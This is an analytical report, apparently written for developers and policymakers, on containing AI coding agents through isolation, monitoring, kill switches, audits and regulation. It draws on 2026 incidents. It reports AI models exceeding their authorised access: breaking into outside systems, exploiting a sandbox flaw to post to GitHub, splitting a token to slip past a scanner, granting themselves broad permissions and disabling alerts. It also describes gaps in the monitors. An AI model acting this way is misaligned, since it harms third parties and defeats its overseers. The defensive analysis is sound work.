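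On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra went out of scope more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gives figures from AISI's pre-launch tests. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of the task in its reasoning every time but still often exceeded them. It frequently asked the user for permission to take certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

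These results are strong evidence that training alone doesn't enforce the access constraint. Astra had a perfect score on OpenAI's planted-target test and then broke the same kind of rule in a different setting. The drop from 60 runs to 2 after the instructions changed is a reason not to treat either number as a fixed property of the model.

The results don't measure the rate for the product customers use. Ordinary customers get Astra with its classifiers on and monitoring that can pause a session, and most of them don't give it hacking exercises it has already failed. Approved defenders, who have looser limits and do more of this kind of work, probably use it under conditions closer to the test's. Measuring the rate for the product would require repeating the simulation with the full safeguards on.

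Astra may instead have attacked because it recognised that its environment was simulated. It often considered this possibility in its reasoning, and AISI is running further experiments to measure how much this affected its behaviour. The findings are much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation. But according to the system card, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted bounds.

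A less ambiguous warning came in July, when agents that AISI was running with classifiers off and live internet access attacked real targets. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", since nothing in the network kept the agents inside the exercise. His explanation seems right, and it is a good argument for network isolation.

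### Isolating the agent

Isolation limits what happens when a model ignores its training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cyber test. On 18 August, OpenAI set out stricter requirements for its research computers:

- Programs that run model-written or otherwise untrusted code need stronger sandboxes. So does any software that could be compromised while it processes a model's output.
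- A single compromise of a workload or a supporting service must not by itself open the way to the internet or to other internal networks.
- Engineers are removing shared services that might be vulnerable, reducing "standing" privileges (permissions that stay on when nobody needs them), and building automated tests that attack the boundaries continuously.

The second requirement is the most useful for anyone designing an agent. Suppose the agent's workspace has no direct internet connection and every request goes through an access gate. If the gate can reach the whole internet, an agent that takes over the gate can too, so a single flaw is enough to defeat the constraint. OpenAI's rule requires another barrier that the agent would also have to defeat, such as a firewall that the gate can't reconfigure and that allows only listed addresses. The two barriers should run different software, because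 the same flaw might otherwise open both.

Tests by OpenAI support the rule. The company tested its models on 22 pieces of software similar to those that protect its internal systems. Astra broke through 10 of them, including one of three programs that control outgoing traffic, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on any of these alone, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround them.

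It is less clear how well the outer barriers would hold. Irregular, a security lab that tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But OpenAI's own experts watched the model go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The two evidently defined "hardened" differently, but either way, a single software barrier isn't enough for a model this capable.

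OpenAI says this kind of isolation caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company first stopped all research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed them one at a time. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August. The requirements also cover OpenAI's research computers, so a company that sells agents has to apply the same principles to its product.

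Privileges determine what an agent can do in the systems that isolation lets it reach. In another of the flagged runs that OpenAI describes, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission across its chat, code and task systems and turned off the approval step, though the job required neither. Agents must not be able to grant permissions, because an agent that can do so can undo any limit on them.

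### Design controls for the coding agent

Following the order of preference, the developer should start by leaving out what it can. By default, a session should have no internet connection. Most jobs need outside access only to download software libraries, and the developer can supply these from its own read-only copy. That copy is a shared service of the kind OpenAI has been removing, so it must not have an internet connection either. A separate process that the agent can't reach should keep it up to date. The developer should also provide a less capable model by default and reserve the strongest one for customers who need it.

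Some jobs need an outside system, such as a customer's test server. For these jobs, the access gate allows only the registered addresses, and a separate firewall enforces the same list. The developer changes the firewall's list through an account that neither the agent nor the gate can use. Each session runs in its own virtual machine, which the developer deletes afterwards so a compromised session can't affect the next customer.

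The agent's instructions should name the authorised systems and state that everything else is out of bounds. AISI's pre-launch results suggest that these few lines of text make a large difference. The model may still not follow them, so the developer shouldn't count them as a barrier.

Classifiers are mainly useful against customers who set out to misuse the agent, and the developer should expect to adjust them as it learns of false refusals. A security firm that tests clients' networks would trigger them constantly. The developer can relax them for such a firm after checking its identity and its written permission from each client. It should keep the gate, the firewall and the virtual machine as strict for the firm as for everyone else, because these controls have to stop more of the misuse once the classifiers are looser.

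Each session gets its own keys, which work for only one system and one job and expire when the session ends. This limits the damage someone can do with a stolen key. The switch that suspends an agent should use a connection that the agent can't interfere with.

All of these controls depend on the list of authorised systems being correct, so the developer needs a person to check new entries before they take effect.

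## Operational controls during use

Operational controls are the actions that people and automated systems take while a model is in use. They are needed because design controls rely on facts that can change after launch. For example, the coding agent's firewall can enforce the list of authorised systems, but someone has to remove a customer's server from the list when the customer sells it. Staff also have to notice when a design control fails, stop the agent and deal with the damage.

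### Release gates

A release gate is a point that a model can't pass until someone with authority has accepted the evidence for its safety. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The advisers can't block a launch themselves, so the gate's strength depends on management's willingness to delay a product that is ready to sell.

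OpenAI has since added gates earlier in a model's life. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended, before OpenAI could expand its internal use. Internal use is risky because staff may connect a model to the wider internet, company code and Slack. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should continue without structured safety documentation, though it described full safety cases as an aspiration.

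By November, software enforced part of this. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that a research job must register and name an approved safety case before it requests output from a model. People still have to judge the quality of the safety case, because the software can check only that an approved one exists.

Gates also depend on tests that may miss important behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models hit a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case, the user told it to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI's tests had not predicted this kind of behaviour, and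 the company found it only because a limited group was using the model under monitoring. The coding agent's developer could similarly start with a few customers whose servers hold nothing sensitive.

The coding agent needs an approval step for every new model, new tool and new entry on the list of authorised systems. A named member of the safety team checks each new entry, and a system stays off the list if nobody answers the request to add it.

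### Monitoring and escalation

In August, OpenAI published the procedure it uses to monitor its own research and internal use:

1. Activation classifiers check every token the model produces.
2. When they find a possible problem, increasingly powerful automated investigators examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
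3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system bringing the activity to light.
4. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step is a good rule because uncertainty leads to a pause. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds roughly 20% overhead, so a developer running its agents on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more to monitor them.

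The procedure covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs and left out some other work with tools. *OpenAI* (2026), an article in the Spanish-language technology outlet Diario TI, reports that the Hugging Face incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running.

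OpenAI described a larger version in October, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first-stage classifiers now also pass on a random 5% of the activity they label harmless, so OpenAI can find out what they miss. Frontier training and the internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the classifiers and go straight to an AI reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. For sensitive work, a final stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs. The coding agent's developer should copy this stage first, because a connection to an unlisted address will appear in the network log whatever the agent writes about it.

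Staff to respond to alerts are harder to provide than classifiers. Diario TI reports that top-priority alerts at OpenAI usually reach staff within 15 minutes, but that false alarms keep the company from running every alert around the clock. Only alerts for frontier training run at all hours. The others run during office hours, except those for internal Codex use, which are switched off.

Coverage is more limited for customers. A version of the system monitors their use of models above the Critical cyber threshold when those models use tools. It can pause a conversation but doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. It covers the Responses API but not Chat Completions, another interface developers use to connect to the models. A company selling an agent should list every route to its model and check that each one is monitored.

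An agent may also interfere with the alerts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. Outside testers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found ways for agents to escape monitoring in an earlier version of the system. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the testers it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the testers had not verified the fixes.

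Anthropic's internal monitoring works mostly after the fact. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), an automated system reviews finished transcripts, and for some traffic it samples only 0.2% of them. That traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained access to real systems. Sampling can show how common a problem is, but at that rate it will almost never catch a particular break-in.

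### How far the agent gets before a pause

Suppose the coding agent takes 10 actions a minute, such as running a command or opening a connection. OpenAI's August targets allow up to 60 minutes between detection and a pause, enough time for 600 actions. If 100 sessions share the same fault, they can take 60,000 actions in that time.

The agent will also have been working before detection. In October, OpenAI's AI reviewer checked frontier training and Codex at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarised its earlier work to free up space. NDTV Profit reports that the company was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent could take another 300 actions in that interval.

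| Path | Time | Actions at 10 a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August targets, from detection to pause | 60 minutes | 600 |
| The same, after waiting 30 minutes for a check | 90 minutes | 900 |
| An alert at 7 pm on Friday that waits until 9 am on Monday | 62 hours | 37,200 |
| A block that checks the action first | None | None, if the block recognises the action |

The delay matters less if the attack is slow. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors running. Business Today reported in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. OpenAI did this reconstruction itself, after it knew what the attack looked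 like, so a real case in September is better evidence. In that case, the monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Even in 18 minutes, the coding agent can take 180 actions. Monitoring this slow can limit a long intrusion, but it can't satisfy a containment constraint that requires someone to stop the breach before data leaves.

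### Blocking high-risk actions first

An automatic block checks an action before it happens. The access gate already does this for addresses. The developer can add similar checks for large outgoing transfers, mass deletions and the use of a key outside its task. If 1% of the agent's actions are of these kinds, the block will check six of the 600 actions in the 60-minute delay.

The block should also suspend the session. Suppose it catches 90% of forbidden actions. If it only refuses them, an agent that makes six attempts has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of succeeding at least once. If the first refusal suspends the session, the agent succeeds only if its first attempt gets through, so the chance falls to 10%.

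This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which overstates the protection from a block that only refuses, because an agent can learn from each refusal. OpenAI's long-horizon model did so when a scanner stopped it from using an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

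Blocking makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one interrupts a customer. Suppose 1,000 simultaneous sessions take 600,000 actions an hour, of which 6,000 are high-risk. If the block wrongly stops 1% of the high-risk actions, it causes 60 interruptions an hour. At five minutes per review, handling them takes five reviewers working around the clock. Applying the same check to every action would take 500. The developer therefore has to limit blocking to a short list of actions whose consequences justify the interruption.

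Frequent false alarms also make reviewers careless. If one of those 6,000 high-risk actions is a real violation, reviewers see about 60 false alarms for each real one. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The auditors also raised three false alarms for every two real catches. This ratio gets worse as misbehaviour becomes rarer.

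In OpenAI's system for its long-horizon model, the user reviews a paused session and can let it continue if the alarm was false. That is reasonable when the user is an employee working on the company's own systems. But the coding agent's customer wants the job finished, and a mistake may harm a third party, so customers should not be able to dismiss an access alert without the developer's agreement.

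### Stopping, rollback and incident response

A command to stop an agent has to reach it quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision. Every job has an identifier, and the software running the model checks it with Control Room before producing output. If a person or a monitor has stopped the job, the software refuses the request. The Indian Express, in *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds*, attributes the delay to a cache, which stores recent permissions so the system can handle the volume of requests. An agent taking 10 actions a minute could take about six more in 35 seconds.

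A failure of Control Room itself also stops model output. This is the safer default, though it means a fault in one service can halt research. CIOL noted in *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* that OpenAI has published neither independent test results for the system nor figures on how often it has stopped a job.

Stopping the model doesn't stop the code around it, and Control Room leaves a job's own code running. If the coding agent has already started a program that copies files, that program may keep running after the model stops. The operators' suspend command must therefore also cut the network link and freeze the virtual machine. Operators should freeze the machine before anyone deletes it, because it may hold the best evidence of what happened.

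Rollback means returning to an earlier model or configuration that staff trust more. It can stop a fault from recurring but can't undo what the agent has already done. When OpenAI's long-horizon model posted its contest results on GitHub, the company quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The post revealed a faster training method, which hurt no one, but stolen passwords posted the same way would also have been impossible to take back.

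Incident response covers everything from the first warning to repairing the harm. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staff are more likely to act on such signals if the developer has decided in advance who can stop the product and who calls the owners of affected computers. There can be many owners to contact. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times.

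Investigators also need a way to read the logs. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident covered about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. The team relied on AI models to read them, spent roughly $400,000 on API credits and had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit tenfold (Hall and Thompson, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026). Developers should arrange the capacity to read logs at this scale before they need it.

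### The decisions to stop in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work on safety grounds during the year.

| What stopped | Decider | Trigger | Duration | Condition for resuming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use of the long-horizon model, disclosed in July | OpenAI | The model got round restrictions | Not known | A new monitor had to catch similar behaviour in replays |
| Training of models meant for release, August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring; for the largest run, also evidence from smaller ones |
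| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, September | OpenAI | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Repairs after attack tests, better monitoring and shutdown |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended | Not known |
| Higher-risk training environments | Anthropic | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks | Not known |

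OpenAI restored limited access to the long-horizon model some weeks before its July announcement. In the replays, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI's rating may fairly describe the outcome, but it is a poor guide to the damage the command could have done.

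OpenAI told reporters in August that its new measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI paused training in September after a model it was training exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, in some cases through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. It said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over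 security concerns*. Harder routes could still exist, as could easy ones that the monitors would have to catch.

OpenAI has since automated part of this decision. Training now runs without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

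Reuters reported the shelved release in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models, but the Astra model listed was still GPT-6 Astra. By December, OpenAI was citing system cards for GPT-6.2. The company may therefore have skipped GPT-6.1 Astra instead of fixing it. Anthropic described its pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and also halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

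These decisions show that developers will stop valuable work, at least for a few weeks. They also depended heavily on the developer's own judgement, since it chose when to stop and what evidence was enough to restart. The coding agent's developer can reduce that discretion by writing the rule down before launch. For example, one confirmed entry into an unauthorised system would suspend every session that could use the same route. The operator on duty could order the suspension alone, but only the safety team could lift it, after reproducing the failure and confirming that the repair stops it.

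### Replacing the model

Change management means checking which existing controls a change could break before the change takes effect. A new model can break many controls at once. OpenAI acknowledges that the evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. For instance, a new model may easily recognize a test environment as artificial when its predecessor did not.

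Replacing the monitoring model is also a risk. In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two other models from the same family. According to Diario TI, OpenAI attributes part of the difference to having tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. A developer that switches to a newer model but keeps the old instructions could therefore lose some detection without noticing.

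OpenAI compares models by having each one continue the same recorded conversations from the same point. When a conversation involves tools, another language model simulates their responses. The coding agent's developer can likewise run old sessions, including every past incident, through a new model before releasing it to customers. The results call for some caution because the new model may notice that the tool responses are simulated.

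The developer should also recalculate how many actions the agent can take during the delay. If the new agent takes 30 actions a minute, the 60-minute path allows 1,800 instead of 600, even with the same monitoring. The developer should release the new model to a small group of customers first and keep the old one ready for a rollback.

Smaller changes need checks too. The September breach came from a configuration mistake, so a second person should review every change to the coding agent's firewall or DNS settings before it goes live.

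## Regulatory controls and outside audit

A developer that writes its own rule for stopping a product can also change that rule the week before a launch. A regulator makes this harder because it has legal power over the company and no product to sell. But the regulator is far above the coding agent in the control structure and usually learns what the agent did only when somebody files a report.

Like any controller, a regulator needs a way to act and a way to find out what is going on. The table compares how the main regimes do both and what happens if a developer refuses to cooperate. The last two rows list voluntary promises.

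| Regime | Controller | What it can order | What it learns, and when | If the developer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | European Commission | Documents, access for testing, safety measures, withdrawal of a model | Reports on each model; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
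| California, SB 53 | Attorney General, with the Office of Emergency Services receiving reports | Nothing in advance | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency | Qualifications and independence of auditors | Auditors' registration details, complaints about them | Nothing, since developers need not hire an auditor |
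| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office can write detailed rules | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Attorney General, with the state emergency agency receiving reports | A yearly outside audit, from 2028 | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
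| White House accord | The companies that signed | Nothing | Whatever the companies share | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer that admits them | Nothing | Whatever the developer lets them see | No legal penalty |

### California turns promises into duties

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and internal use, but the developer decides what to promise on each.

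This lets the rules change as fast as the technology, which a statute can't do, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. If the coding agent's developer promises that two people will check every new entry on the list of authorised systems, one unchecked entry is a violation. The Attorney General would have little to sue over if the developer had promised only "appropriate network controls". The developer can also change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could loosen a rule on launch day and justify the change a month later.

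The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

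- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Suppose the coding agent enters a hospital's network and copies every patient record, but nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. The developer would probably not have to report this to California under SB 53, unless the agent also deceived the developer to avoid monitoring. Data-breach laws may still require a notice, but the officials responsible for frontier AI might never hear about a clear violation of the access constraint.

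If the intrusion shut down a ward and a patient died, the third item would probably apply. But the statute doesn't define "loss of control", and Carlucci and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code defines it well enough for consistent oversight. A developer's lawyers could therefore dispute whether the item applies.

### The EU can take a model off the market

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

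The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out procedures for meeting these broad duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories keep a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each model. They report an incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, ten if someone dies, and 15 if it causes other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The theft of the hospital's records could well fall under the five-day rule, even if nobody was injured.

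Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models. It can demand documents, test a model directly or through experts it appoints, and require the provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. SB 53 gives no California official comparable powers.

For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than an hour's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue. A developer could reasonably treat California's penalty as a cost of doing business. The power to withdraw a model probably matters more than either penalty, but the Commission would have to gather evidence first, and the agent would keep running in the meantime.

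### New York and Illinois shorten the deadline

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Act adopts some of California's key definitions but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. This power could be the Act's most useful feature, because the office can respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for the legislature.

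The amendment also brought New York's rules on which companies are covered closer to California's. The act now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate text repeats California's acknowledgement that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

In December 2025, before the amendment, the governor's office described the 72-hour reporting deadline as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). On that reading, a slow investigation postpones the deadline. The report can be brief. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. These details are enough to alert an official but not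 to explain what went wrong.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Developers must send incident reports to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to have a framework and undergo audits do not begin until 1 January 2028. The law firm also argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers will deploy the same models everywhere. A developer therefore has to plan its reporting around the shortest deadline that could apply to it.

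### What an outside audit can find

Illinois is the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in the California or New York laws. Each year, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the findings, as Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* explains. The statute also sets requirements for auditor access and record-keeping, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

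A compliance audit mainly checks whether a company did what it said it would do. Before the Moerdijk explosion, inspectors had mostly confirmed that the plant's procedures existed on paper. An auditor of the coding agent could likewise confirm that two people approved every address on the list of authorised systems without checking whether the list had grown too long. To check that, the auditor would have to compare the list with the jobs customers are doing and with the network logs. METR needed about $400,000 of API credits to read the transcripts from a single incident, so an audit this thorough would be expensive.

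Audits can also go out of date, because a yearly audit may describe a model that customers no longer use. The developer could reduce this problem by having the auditor test the company's procedure for approving new models, which should change less often than the models do.

California has taken the opposite approach and regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage one to operate in California. An audit that follows the state's standards will count as evidence in court but won't settle the case. An earlier draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a developer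 with a certified model had taken reasonable care. Dropping that presumption was sensible, because it would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before carrying out any audit needed for compliance with state law. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Each audit report must list what the auditor could not assess and any gaps in the evidence or access. This may be the most valuable requirement in the law, since a clean report is weak evidence if the auditor never saw the network logs.

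The register has weaknesses too. The audited company pays for the audit and receives the report, which the law doesn't require it to publish. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work at a frontier lab the following year therefore has a reason to be lenient. Illinois's audit duty also begins a year before California must have its register.

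### How OpenAI turns the law into procedures

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's framework under SB 53 and also the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU's Code. It sets out roughly this sequence:

1. Before release, OpenAI tests the model and compares its abilities with three tiers of danger. There are separate tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory.
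2. The company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, OpenAI adds safeguards or doesn't deploy the model. If it is, the company records why, along with foreseeable conditions that would undermine that reasoning.
3. After release, staff triage possible incidents, which may come to light through monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. A response team contains the problem and looks for the cause, and OpenAI checks whether any law requires a report.
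4. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether the report on each of its most capable models needs an update. It reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

The second step is the most useful to an auditor. For example, if OpenAI wrote that its reasoning depended on a model having no internet access during training, an auditor could check whether that was still true.

The framework also partly addresses Carlucci and colleagues' finding that the public record names no owner for risk assessments and incident reports. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the EU Code, with the Irish company's board overseeing systemic risk there. It still doesn't identify who files an incident report, and it includes a commitment to meet "the required deadlines" without listing them.

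Some of OpenAI's wording is narrower than SB 53's. The statute counts deaths and serious injuries towards its threshold of 50 people, while OpenAI's definition mentions only deaths, as one example of severe harm. SB 53 also lists cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's cyber category is mostly about helping human attackers, and its loss-of-control category repeats the statute's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) but leaves out cyberattacks. A break-in by an agent acting on its own could still count as evading its developer's or user's controls, but it deserves an explicit mention after the incidents of 2026.

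Ordinary engineering statements in the framework can also become legal commitments. For example, it states that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", where egress means outgoing network traffic. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so OpenAI has to be able to defend this statement in California. However, "by default" allows exceptions, and outsiders can't see how many there are.

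### What outsiders can check and who can enforce it

Anyone can compare a developer's framework with the report it must publish alongside each new model, and may find that the developer didn't run a test it had promised. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

The most useful information for judging whether controls work is confidential. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's public records law because publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymises the incidents, so readers could learn that incidents had doubled but not which company's safeguards had failed. Developers may also redact their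 published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must keep the full versions for five years.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The office must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review the public's. This discretion is a weakness for a product like the coding agent, whose victims may notice a breach before the developer does.

Only the state attorneys general can enforce the three state laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If an AI agent stole a hospital's records, the hospital couldn't sue under these laws and would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

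### Promises without a regulator

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

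The accord covers companies in every state, and its signatories can hire an auditor before 2028. But if a signatory dropped its auditor after a bad report, nobody could sue it for breaking the accord. The accord may be most useful as practice for the Illinois audits.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed his company to admitting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

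An on-site evaluator could notice within days that staff had switched off an alert, whereas a yearly auditor might find out months later. But finding a problem sooner doesn't give evaluators any power to act on it. If they can report only to the management that let them in, they are closer to consultants than to inspectors. Their agreement with the developer would be much stronger if it let them warn the board and a regulator directly, and if the developer couldn't end it during an investigation.

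### The arguments over mandatory rules

OpenAI now advocates mandatory rules. Lehane argued in September that frontier labs largely set their own rules for managing these models' risks, and that Congress should replace those rules with national requirements based on what models can do. He added that the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to endorse some state bills it had previously declined to support. California's governor signed two of the endorsed bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day.

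This support deserves some scepticism, since neither law requires OpenAI to hire an auditor. But OpenAI also backed Illinois's SB 315, which does require one.

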